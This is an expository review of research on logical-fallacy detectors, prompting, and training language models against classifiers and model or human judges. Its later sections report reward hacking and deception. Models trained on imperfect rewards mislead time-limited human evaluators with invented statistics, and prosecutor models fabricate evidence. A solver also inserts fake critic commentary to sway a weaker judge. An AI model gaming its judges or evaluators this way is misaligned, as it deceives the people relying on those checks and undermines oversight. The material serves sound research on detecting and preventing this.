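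The gap in how often matched and wrong-scheme arguments received the original label ranged from 10.7 to 73.1 points across the eight fallacy types. In a smaller collection called Argotario, the classifier flagged 78.8% of matched arguments from authority but only 6.8% of matched generalisations, which was below its 11.7% rate on ordinary "none" texts. Singh and colleagues warn against reading 58.9% as the rate to expect from a detector in use, because the figure depends on the generator as well as the classifier.

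### The same arguments in three wordings

The closest thing to a test of wording alone comes from Touché, which organises competitions in the automatic analysis of arguments. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) describes a set of Reddit comments in which the organisers chose each sound argument for its resemblance to a particular type of fallacy. Each comment exists in three versions: the original, a self-contained rewrite that adds context from the discussion, and a label-aware rewrite by a model that knew the correct labels. According to guidelines from Touché (2026), the organisers had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the comments and asked it to preserve each one's tone and stance.

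Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa classifier on the 473 sound arguments.

| Version of the sound arguments | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Original comment | 24.6% |
| Self-contained rewrite | 26.2% |
| Label-aware rewrite | 36.6% |

The self-contained rewrite added about nine words on average and many more contractions, but the rate rose by only 1.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. Ordinary changes of style therefore seem to make little difference to the total. The label-aware rewrite, which was meant to make the type of reasoning easier to identify, raised the rate by another 10.4 points, although the arguments were still supposed to be sound. So wording appears to matter when it makes the type of reasoning easier to identify. A writer could presumably lower the rate by making the type of reasoning harder to identify, but the audit did not test that.

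Totals can hide changes in individual verdicts. If the classifier stopped flagging fifty arguments after the rewrite and began flagging fifty-eight others, the total flagged would rise by eight, or about 1.7 percentage points. A script that keeps whichever version passes would still get the first fifty past the classifier. The audit reports only totals, so its results don't rule out that small style changes often help individual arguments pass.

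The label-aware version may also differ from the original in more than wording. In Touché's published example of a fallacious argument, the original writer has had bad experiences with a few Hondas and concludes that the brand is overrated. In the label-aware version, the writer claims that every Honda ever made is unreliable and that two bad cars are all the proof anyone needs, which makes the argument worse as well as more explicit. The rewriting model had no fallacy to emphasise in the sound arguments, but it may have altered their claims too. Singh and colleagues treated this version as an artefact of how the organisers built the data and left it out of their main comparison.

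When the classifier flagged a self-contained Touché argument in the audit, it named the type of fallacy that the argument resembled only 15.1% of the time. Guessing among the eight types, which were about equally common, would give about 12.5%. This result fits poorly with the idea that the classifier recognises schemes. However, the organisers' notion of resemblance may not correspond closely to Walton's schemes, or the generated arguments may express their schemes more clearly than people usually do, in which case Scheme Foils would exaggerate how well the classifier recognises schemes in ordinary writing.

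### Training on near-identical pairs

Developers can try to train a detector not to rely on surface cues. Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried this with 703 pairs of short arguments written by GPT-4. (Navyansh Singh is also the first author of the Scheme Foils study.) The two arguments in each pair were meant to share a topic, structure, tone and most of their words, but only one was meant to be sound. In one pair, both arguments start from the premise that a man hasn't eaten for twelve hours. One concludes that he is probably hungry, and the other that he must be a terrible guitar player.

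Singh fine-tuned separate copies of a classifier on CoCoLoFa alone and on CoCoLoFa plus the pairs, three times each. The test set had 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound arguments contained phrases that Singh suspected of triggering false alarms, such as "experts say" or "therefore".

| Training data | Sound arguments flagged | Fallacies missed | F1 on CoCoLoFa's own test |
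|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa alone | 64.0% | 16.0% | 86.2 |
| CoCoLoFa plus the pairs | 26.7% | 4.7% | 86.6 |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, but the two classifiers scored almost the same on CoCoLoFa's own test, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the improvement. One sound argument in the new test cites studies showing that exercise improves cardiovascular health and concludes that the writer should go to the gym more often. The first classifier flagged this argument as a fallacy, but the second did not.

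These results come from a single training run, and such classifiers can vary from run to run. The test set may also be biased, because Singh's team had already formed a view about which phrases caused trouble when they found the arguments by keyword search, chose which to include and lightly paraphrased them. Two independent annotators agreed with each other on 88.3% of a sample of 60, which supports the labels but can't show that the selection was representative.

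The retrained classifier may also have learned new cues. In both pairs Singh uses to explain the method, the fallacious version says something "must" be so, while the sound version uses "probably" or "because". A fallacy about vitamins that the classifier caught also contains "must". These few examples can't establish a pattern across all 703 pairs, but checking them would be easy. If the classifier does rely on "must", a writer might get past it by avoiding the word without improving the argument.

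### How much the prompt matters

When a detector is just a language model and an instruction, its developer hasn't given it any labelled fallacies to overfit to. Singh and colleagues tested three such detectors in August 2026 on the same CoCoLoFa material. They gave each model both of their prompts, one asking for a label and the other for a yes or no, and didn't let it write out any reasoning before answering.

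| Detector | Ordinary "none" texts flagged | Matched sound arguments flagged | Gap when naming the type | Gap when answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 points | −7.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 points | −33.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 points | −25.6 points |

When they had to name a fallacy type, both Claude models flagged more of the matched sound arguments than of the ordinary texts. When they only had to answer yes or no, they flagged more of the ordinary texts. Qwen flagged nearly equal shares of the two when naming a type, but clearly more of the ordinary texts when answering yes or no. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the list of labels. A model that has to choose a type will usually answer "none" for a clumsy comment that fits none of the eight types, but a model that only has to answer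 yes or no can still object to it.

The labels still followed the schemes in all three models, with matched arguments receiving the original fallacy's label 25.5 to 45.6 percentage points more often than wrong-scheme arguments. The effect was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in the less capable Haiku 4.5. But this comparison uses the prompt that asks for the type of fallacy, so it reveals little about how a model answers a plain yes-or-no question. A developer using one of these models as a reward would need to measure its errors with the exact prompt used for that reward.

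Singh found that prompting had even larger effects on two older models from Meta's Llama family, using the same 300 arguments. One prompt asked for a choice between "VALID" and "FALLACY" and briefly defined both. Another asked only whether the argument had a logical fallacy. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 9.3% of the sound arguments with the first prompt and 54.0% with the second. The larger Llama-3.3-70B flagged 18.7% and 74.0%. Adding four worked examples to a plain question gave rates in between. Neither model missed more than 2% of the fallacies with any of these prompts.

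Changing the prompt thus made more difference than the 703 training pairs had made to the fine-tuned classifier. Singh suggests that the models err on the side of flagging assertive reasoning unless instructed otherwise. The plain question may also imply that there is a fallacy to find. Neither explanation has been tested directly. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) instead added counterarguments, explanations and the argument's apparent goal to the prompt. They report F1 gains of up to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models without fine-tuning.

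None of the prompted detectors in the two studies by Singh could reason at length before answering. A current model that first reasons about who the source is and what that person knows might do considerably better. The results apply most directly to detectors that use little compute and return a label at once, which are also the easiest for a developer to run millions of times during training.

### Fallacies that get through

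Rewording can only work if detectors miss some fallacies, and there is some evidence that they do. When Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa classifier misjudged a fallacy in the collection's own test set, it usually answered "none" (76.9% of these errors) rather than naming the wrong type of fallacy. That percentage covers only the errors, so it doesn't show how many fallacies the classifier missed. The researchers checked that the result wasn't simply due to how often the classifier answers "none".

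Singh's retrained classifier missed seven fallacies, which Singh describes as lacking strong surface cues. They included appeals to pity, attacks on a speaker's group and claims that one event caused another merely because it came first. One of the seven asks readers to think of the poor children who will suffer if a charity programme isn't approved. This suggests that fallacies without such cues may escape detection. But the missed fallacies are different from the ones the classifier caught, so the comparison doesn't show that a caught fallacy would have escaped if it had been reworded.

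The Touché competition comes closer, because it includes fallacious arguments in more than one wording. In the official results (Touché, 2026), a RoBERTa system from the team Veritas missed 33.0% of the fallacies in the self-contained version and 7.8% in the label-aware one. A system from another team, uzhcl-for-the-win, missed 36.5% and 2.6%. Both systems missed far more fallacies in the self-contained version, where the text makes them less explicit.

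That reading needs much caution. The teams submitted separate runs for each version and may have trained a separate system for each, so the results may not compare the same detector on two wordings. The label-aware text can also contain a worse argument, as the Honda example shows. The rewriting also seems to have left strong verbal clues to the labels. A simple system based on word frequencies reached an F1 of 0.875 on the label-aware text, higher than the best system of any kind on the self-contained text (0.807).

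The organisers' language-model baseline appears under the same name for both versions, so it may be a fairer comparison. On the self-contained text, it flagged 77.4% of the fallacies and 77.1% of the sound arguments, which is barely better than chance. On the label-aware text, it flagged 93.9% of the fallacies and 87.3% of the sound arguments, so more explicit wording made it flag more of both.

Detectors can also fail on fallacies because the topic is new. In *Case-Based Reasoning with Language Models for Classification of Logical Fallacies* (2023), Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues trained classifiers on quiz-style examples collected by Jin and colleagues, then tested them on fallacies about climate change. The F1 score of their best standard model, ELECTRA, fell from 0.60 to 0.22. The drop suggests that the classifiers had learned features tied to the original examples. But neither set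 includes sound arguments, so the score measures only how well the classifiers named each fallacy, and a misnamed fallacy is still flagged.

There appears to be no published test that takes fallacies a detector has caught, rewords them without changing the inference, and gives them to the same detector again, although one may exist. Such a test would need to check that the inference stayed the same. Researchers in automated fact-checking do test reworded false claims, and *AtomEval* (2026) found that the usual success rates for these rewordings can be substantially inflated because they count rewrites that changed the claim.

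Singh's figures give a rough idea of how effective rewording would have to be. To make a fallacy more likely to pass than a typical sound argument from that test set, rewording would have to raise its chance of passing from 16% to more than 36% with the classifier trained on CoCoLoFa alone, and from 4.7% to more than 73.3% with the retrained classifier. The first increase looks achievable for a model that can try many phrasings, and the second looks much harder, but nobody seems to have measured either.

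## Experiments that train or prompt models to avoid fallacies

In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to training a model against a fallacy detector. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral to write arguments with fewer fallacies. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. GPT-4 found roughly half as many fallacies in the models' arguments after training as before.

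The models wrote each argument from scratch, so there was no flawed original to repair or reword. But it is still unclear whether the trained models learned to draw better inferences or to avoid the kind of wording that GPT-4 associates with fallacies.

### How the training worked

Mouchel and colleagues took 1,968 short arguments from the ExplaGraphs collection, each supporting or opposing a stated topic. They used ChatGPT to write four fallacious counterparts to each argument, giving 7,872 pairs. The pairs covered thirteen fallacy types in the proportions found in Jin and colleagues' quiz-site collection. The most common type, at 18%, was faulty generalisation, or drawing a conclusion about all or many cases from too little evidence. In one pair, the topic is that urbanisation is terrible for the planet. The sound argument is "Urbanization increases pollution", and the fallacious one is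 a false dilemma between destroying the planet and hindering economic growth.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model to imitate the sound arguments and used this version as the baseline. They then tried four standard methods for training a model to prefer one kind of text to another. Only PPO used an explicit reward model, a classifier trained to tell the sound arguments from the fallacious ones, to score the arguments that the language model wrote. The other three methods (DPO, KTO and CPO) trained the language model directly on the pairs.

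The researchers' own method, fallacy-informed preference optimisation (FIPO), adds a second task to CPO. A small classifier attached to the language model's last layer has to name the type of fallacy in each argument, or label it "not a fallacy". The combined loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_0 \log P_0(y_s) + w_k \log P_k(y_f)\,\right]$$

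Here y_s is the sound argument in a pair, y_f is the fallacious one, and k is its fallacy type. P_k is the probability the attached classifier assigns to type k, and P_0 is the probability it assigns to "not a fallacy". The weight w_k is the share of type k among the pairs, so mistakes about common types count the most, and w_0 equals the smallest of those shares. The researchers set λ to 0.3.

FIPO's added loss trains the model to recognise fallacies in other people's text, which is meant to carry over to its own writing. Because this loss never scores anything the model writes, the PPO version is closer to training against a detector, although FIPO gave the best results.

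### What GPT-4 found

GPT-4 judged 400 arguments from each version of each model. The table shows the percentage it labelled with the most relevant fallacy types.

| Fallacy type | Llama-2 baseline | Llama-2 PPO | Llama-2 FIPO | Mistral baseline | Mistral PPO | Mistral FIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5 | 17.5 | 7 | 23 | 22.25 | 9.5 |
| False causality | 2.5 | 4.25 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 5 | 4 |
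| Appeal to emotion | 1 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| False dilemma | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All types | 34.5 | 26 | 17 | 32.5 | 29 | 19.5 |

The PPO results are modest considering that the reward classifier was more than 95% accurate. That accuracy may be misleading, because people wrote the sound arguments and ChatGPT wrote all the fallacious ones. A classifier could do well on such data by recognising ChatGPT's style or by using length. In the urbanisation example, the sound argument has three words and the fallacious one has sixteen. If the classifier relied on such cues, the language model could have received high rewards for arguments that GPT-4 still labelled fallacious. Alternatively, PPO may not have raised the reward very far. Running the reward classifier on the finished model's arguments would help distinguish these explanations.

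FIPO was trained on the same pairs, so it could have learned the same cues. But GPT-4 wasn't used in the training, so its classifications are better evidence than the reward classifier's would be. They aren't fully independent, because ChatGPT comes from the same developer and the two models may identify fallacies by similar features.

The whole improvement under FIPO came from faulty generalisations, which fell from 110 to 28 of Llama-2's 400 arguments. All other fallacies together rose from 28 to 40. For Mistral, the other types stayed at about 10%. Faulty generalisation also had the largest weight in the added loss, and the weights seem to have mattered. When Mouchel and colleagues removed the weights, Llama-2's fallacy rate was 29%, about the same as with CPO alone (28%).

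This pattern could mean that the model learned to avoid the typical wording of generalisations and used other fallacies instead. But the increases are small. Llama-2's appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 4 arguments to 10, which could be chance. GPT-4 also had to choose a single label for each argument. If training removed a generalisation from an argument that also appealed to emotion, GPT-4 might have labelled it an appeal to emotion, even though the argument had improved.

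It's also unclear how many of the supposed generalisations were faulty. GPT-4 flagged about a third of the baseline models' arguments, even though those models had learned to imitate arguments that the researchers assumed were sound. Perhaps the imitations were worse than the originals, or perhaps GPT-4 tends to flag very short arguments because they offer so little evidence. A model could avoid some of these flags by writing that urbanisation "can increase" pollution, but the hedge would be cosmetic if the sentence still had to support the claim that urbanisation is terrible for the planet.

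### New topics

Mouchel and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 versions on 100 topics from a different source, Debatepedia. The baseline's fallacy rate was much higher there, at 58%, and FIPO reduced it to 45%. Faulty generalisations did not fall (17% before and 18% after), and appeals to emotion rose from 7% to 12%. KTO, which has no added classification loss, did about as well as FIPO, with 44%. CPO, which FIPO builds on, did worse than the baseline, with 63%.

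Llama-2's improvement at avoiding generalisations from thin evidence didn't carry over to new topics, which suggests it had learned something specific to the ExplaGraphs arguments, such as their typical phrasing. But the share of arguments that GPT-4 considered irrelevant to the topic fell from 12% to zero. This is harder to explain as rewording, because an irrelevant premise usually stays irrelevant however it is phrased. With only 100 arguments per version, a few of these changes may be due to chance.

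### Why the human judgments don't settle it

Crowd workers compared 200 arguments from each trained version of Llama-2 with the baseline's arguments on the same topics. They preferred FIPO's argument in 46% of cases and the baseline's in 23%, and called the rest ties. CPO's arguments won slightly more often (50.3%) but also lost far more often (40.3%).

People's two-to-one preference for the arguments from FIPO is the best evidence in the experiment that the arguments really improved. If FIPO had only taught Llama-2 to hide its fallacies from GPT-4, people would have had no obvious reason to prefer them. However, the instructions told workers to choose the argument that most clearly addressed the topic and stance, and an argument can become clearer and more relevant without a better inference. A larger λ also reduced the fallacy rate further but made the arguments worse overall.

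In a separate task, three workers saw GPT-4's verdict on each argument and said whether they agreed. The majority sided with GPT-4 95.5% of the time. This figure may overstate the support for the fallacy rates, because workers who have just read a verdict might go along with it, especially when the question is hard. Workers did find fallacies hard to label when Mouchel and colleagues had earlier given them 200 arguments without GPT-4's answers, and a majority agreed on a label in only 47% of cases. Part of the gap may come from the task itself, since choosing among fourteen labels is harder than answering yes or no.

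High agreement can also hide the fallacies GPT-4 misses, which are the errors that matter most here. Suppose GPT-4 correctly flags 17 of 100 arguments and misses another 10 that are fallacious but well disguised. If the workers notice half of the misses and accept every other verdict, they agree with GPT-4 95% of the time, although the true fallacy rate is 27%. The researchers also labelled 200 arguments themselves and found more irrelevant arguments than GPT-4 did. To tell whether a model had repaired an argument or only reworded it, people would have to judge the inferences without seeing GPT-4's verdict or knowing which model wrote the argument.

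### Prompting alone

Mouchel and colleagues first prompted models to avoid fallacies, before any training. The longer of their two prompts defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the model not to write a fallacy. GPT-4 then judged arguments on 100 topics.

| Model | Fallacy rate with a plain request | Fallacy rate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 55% | 21% |
| Mistral | 38% | 18% |
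| ChatGPT | 21% | 14% |

The instruction brought Llama-2 to within a few points of FIPO's 17%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because these models weren't fine-tuned on ExplaGraphs and the set of topics was smaller. But a few sentences of instruction clearly helped a lot, at least as judged by GPT-4.

With the instruction, Llama-2's circular arguments fell from 29% to 5%, while its faulty generalisations fell only from 13% to 9%. A model can stop GPT-4 from calling an argument circular by repairing it with an added reason, or by merely restating the topic in less similar words, and either change lowers the measured fallacy rate.

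### Rewriting political fallacies

When a system revises existing text, readers can compare the argument before and after. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool for analysing political debates. A classifier finds the fallacious passage and names its type, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B then writes a replacement.

The model learned from FallacyFix, a set of 747 passages from US presidential debates with repaired versions. Of these passages, 56% use loaded language, and the others appeal to patriotism, pity, fear or popular opinion. Many of the repairs delete or soften the offending words. One deletes a candidate's remark that he put his career on the line for the future of America. Another changes people who "struggled with this for years" to people who "had issues for years".

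Rewording can repair loaded language, because the fault lies partly in the words. But it gives a model little practice in fixing an inference. FallacyFix contains no examples of false cause, slippery slope or personal attack, although the tool's detector covers all three. Goffredo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail on fallacy types outside its training set, and they found personal attacks harder to repair than emotional appeals.

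Softer wording can also introduce a new claim. In the paper's main illustration, a speaker says that there have been "very divisive, dark things said about Muslims". In the tool's version, numerous statements about Muslims "have caused division and concern". This replaces a description of the remarks with a claim about their effects, for which the new version gives no evidence.

Goffredo and colleagues checked the repairs with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representation of words to measure how similar two texts are. The version of Llama 3 in the tool scored 0.97, compared with 0.57 before fine-tuning. The high score means that the model learned to produce text much like FallacyFix's repairs. It is weak evidence that the model fixed the reasoning, because a repair and the original fallacy may share most of their words.

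Seventeen volunteers also rated 15 repaired arguments on a five-point scale. The average ratings were 4.03 for relevance and 4.17 for the suitability of the repair, but only 3.76 for cogency, the rating closest to soundness. The volunteers didn't rate the original arguments, so the scores can't show whether cogency improved. The tool shows what its developers accept as a repair, but they didn't report running its detector again on the repaired text, so their results don't show whether the repairs would pass.

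### Rewriting under pressure from a classifier

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, did train a model against a classifier. Theirs detects inappropriate arguments, a category that includes excessive emotion, unclear reasoning and unwillingness to engage with others. This overlaps with fallacies but is mostly about how people argue. The reward for a rewritten argument was

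$$r = \alpha \cdot \text{similarity} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{appropriateness}$$

where the similarity to the original came from BERTScore and the appropriateness from the classifier. A further penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA.

The researchers trained versions with different balances between the two goals and tested them on 225 inappropriate arguments. They also hired people to rewrite the same arguments. Other people then rated all the rewrites from 1 to 5 without relying on the classifier.

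| Source of the rewrite | Share the classifier passed | Appropriateness, rated by people | Similarity in meaning, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.1% | 3.22 | 4.17 |
| Trained, equal weights | 82.7% | 3.15 | 3.38 |
| Trained on appropriateness only | 96.0% | 3.77 | 2.65 |
| Human writers | 77.3% | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With equal weights, the pass rate rose by about 20 points, but people found the rewrites no more appropriate than before. The classifier also passed more of this model's rewrites than of the human writers', whereas people scored the human rewrites clearly higher. The model may have partly learned to satisfy the classifier without satisfying readers, which would explain this gap. The test classifiers were closely related to the reward classifier, so they probably shared many of its weaknesses.

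The version trained only on appropriateness fits this account less well. It had the strongest incentive to exploit the classifier, yet people rated its arguments the most appropriate and, in a separate comparison, ranked them best overall. It succeeded largely by replacing the original text. Some raters noticed that its rewrites occasionally neutralised or reversed the writer's position, sometimes by changing a single word such as "not". Readers may like a polite rewrite that argues for the opposite conclusion even though it doesn't repair the original argument.

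A similarity reward discourages such replacements, but it can also discourage repairs when the original argument is fallacious. In the dry-summers example, calling the talk-show host a "respected broadcaster" preserves more of the text than citing a climatologist's evidence, so a similarity measure would probably favour the rewording. The equal-weight results may reflect a similar conflict, since the similarity reward discouraged some of the changes that readers wanted. Ziegenbein and colleagues warn that somebody could also use their method to get past a platform's moderation, by probing its classifier and adapting the text.

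### Checking each edit

A successor to this method checks each change separately, which is meant to preserve the original meaning. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to suggest edits that a writer can accept or reject one at a time. An edit passes only if the new sentence is similar enough to the old one and at least as fluent, and if the additions and deletions follow a pattern typical of human editors. The reward combines the share of edits that pass with an appropriateness classifier's output for the whole argument.

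Training the model on the classifier's verdict alone raised the share of its revised arguments that passed the classifier from 40.4% to 89.8%. With all three checks in place, only 42.2% passed, so much of the gain from unrestricted training seems to have come from edits that the checks would reject. Training with the checks still raised the share of arguments that passed from 29.8% to 36.4%, counting only edits that satisfied the checks.

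Small changes can still add up. When Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the model's output back to it for eleven rounds, the share of arguments that passed the classifier rose by 24 percentage points. The share of edits that passed the similarity check hardly changed, but the BERTScore similarity between the final argument and the original fell by 0.243, which they call "meaning drift". Three readers nevertheless ranked the eleventh-round versions first in 82% of their comparisons. They were judging overall quality, so they could favor a better argument even if it was no longer the one the writer had made.

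A script that revises an argument until a fallacy detector passes it might compare each draft only with the previous one. The argument can then change completely without any single revision failing the comparison. Comparing each draft with the original would catch this drift, but it wouldn't show whether the inference had improved.

### Penalising tactics that a judge flags

In a more recent experiment, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor received a list of evidence and tried to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. In one set of runs, the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each of eleven kinds of misconduct that a judge model found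 in the prosecutor's messages. These included distortions, such as inventing evidence, and coercion, such as threats. They are not the usual fallacy types, but the set-up is close to training against a fallacy detector because the prosecutor had an incentive to do what the judge model penalized.

The penalty reduced the average number of flagged tactics by 56.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and 55.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Coercion fell more than distortion. Coercion can often be recognised from wording such as "I urge you to update your belief", whereas spotting invented evidence requires checking the message against the list. The models may therefore have changed their wording more readily than their claims. But Wei and colleagues used the same judge model to impose the penalty and to measure the result, so some of the reduction may come from tactics that the judge no longer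 recognised.

Some models first learned from 614 examples in which GPT-5.4-mini argued without any flagged tactics. With the same penalty, their use of flagged tactics fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and the larger model became more persuasive than it did without the examples. This fits the theoretical point that training strengthens good arguments more easily when the model already produces them.

Instructions had less effect here than in the FIPO experiment. Defining acceptable and unacceptable tactics in the prompt reduced flagged tactics by 6.2% and 13.8% before training. The benefit faded once the researchers trained the models for persuasion without a penalty. The models sometimes identified the unacceptable tactics in their written reasoning but still used them in their messages.

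Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the models to recognise invented evidence, using an added loss much like FIPO's. They controlled for surface cues more carefully, by including paraphrases of real evidence and false versions that differed from it in one detail. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many flagged tactics as before. One likely reason the outcome differed from FIPO's is that FIPO's main loss also favoured sound arguments over fallacious ones, whereas the prosecutor models were rewarded for persuading the juror, and invented evidence tended to help them do so.

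## Experiments that reward models for convincing a judge

Developers often reward a model only for getting a judge to approve its answer. The judge may be a person or a general-purpose language model, and it accepts or rejects the answer without indicating whether the argument contains a fallacy. Researchers have mostly studied this training on tasks with known right answers, where they can check how often the judge is wrong.

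### Human judges with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. The reward comes from a reward model trained to predict people's ratings.

In one task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers knew the right answers but based the rewards on imperfect stand-ins for human approval. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study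 had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. These evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
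|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase there can't come from the trained model failing on different problems. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem.

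Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one case, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with selective quotations or invented statistics that people found convincing, and its causal fallacies were subtler. These observations come from reading examples and the evaluators' comments. Nobody counted the fallacies, so the trained model may have committed fewer, or as many in a less obvious form.

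This resembles rewording because approval went up but correctness did not. However, no detector flagged fallacies during training, so the model wasn't revising arguments to avoid flags. The changes also went beyond wording. An argument that no longer contradicts itself has lost a real fault, even if its conclusion is still wrong, and an invented statistic is a false premise, like the invented climatologist in the dry-summers example. A fallacy detector could therefore be right to flag fewer of these arguments, even though they misled readers more often.

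The experiment used small models, and its evaluators had little time. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more capable evaluators would have been harder to mislead. The evaluators judged only whether each output was correct, and a reader who had to identify the weakest step in an argument might notice more errors.

### A model as the judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, tests what happens when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means exploiting errors in the reward to raise it instead of doing the task better.

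The task was competition mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 66.7% of the test questions and did not change during training. The model being trained belonged to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It started slightly below the judge's level but soon overtook the judge. In the baseline, this model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

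They measured reward hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{s\,(1-s)}}$$

Here J is again the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, c is the share of all answers that are correct, and s is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, so the MCC is 0.69. If the model still gets 70 answers right but the judge later accepts 69 of them and 24 wrong ones, the model's reward rises from 69% to 93% while the MCC falls to 0.33.

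The baseline followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A developer without the true answers would see only the rising reward and would not know when to stop training.

### Stylistic biases of model judges

The baseline model learned to write commentary in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The model also used authoritative language and sometimes wrote that the problem was flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

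One problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch for a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. The model's solution depended on the ninth letter being typed first, although the secretary might have typed it before lunch or might receive it later. The solution also included long commentary about how the critic could find no flaws and the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it. This one example can't show that the commentary changed the verdict, but the commentary gives no reason to believe the answer, so any effect it had would come from surface cues.

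The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language, but these evidently weren't enough. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions made the problem worse, because it favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness. Kenton and colleagues also had the model write its solutions in short numbered steps, which were supposed to be easier to check. The model's accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster.

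Another of their results may explain why models learn such tricks easily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the ability to solve new problems fell much more than the ability to convince the judge about them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little from question to question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If the weaknesses of fallacy detectors are also similar across topics, a phrase that hides a bad argument about rainfall might also hide one about vaccines.

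### What an opponent changes

In the debate version of the experiment, a critic reads the solution and tells the judge what is wrong with it. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. Debate was proposed in 2018 as a way to make AI systems easier to supervise, and earlier attempts to train debaters had mixed results. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate, after previous training experiments had found no significant improvement. However, its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading questions rather than solving problems.

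An opponent makes rewording less effective because it can point out the fault that the wording hides. A solver may describe the talk-show host as a "respected broadcaster", but an opponent who recognises the name can tell the judge that he has no training in climate science.

Some invented figures show what this requires. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 80% of disguised fallacies and 70% of sound arguments, so that disguise pays. Now add a critic, whose weak objections lower either figure by ten points. Against a disguised fallacy, the critic also has a probability q of finding the real fault, in which case the judge accepts the argument only 20% of the time. The disguised fallacy's overall chance of acceptance is

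$$0.2q + 0.7(1-q) = 0.7 - 0.5q$$

A sound argument has a 0.6 chance of being accepted, so it does better than a fallacious one once q exceeds 0.2, meaning the critic finds the fault more than one time in five. This works only because the judge takes real objections more seriously than weak ones. If any confident objection cut acceptance to 20%, sound and fallacious arguments would do equally badly, and the solver would have no reason to prefer sound ones.

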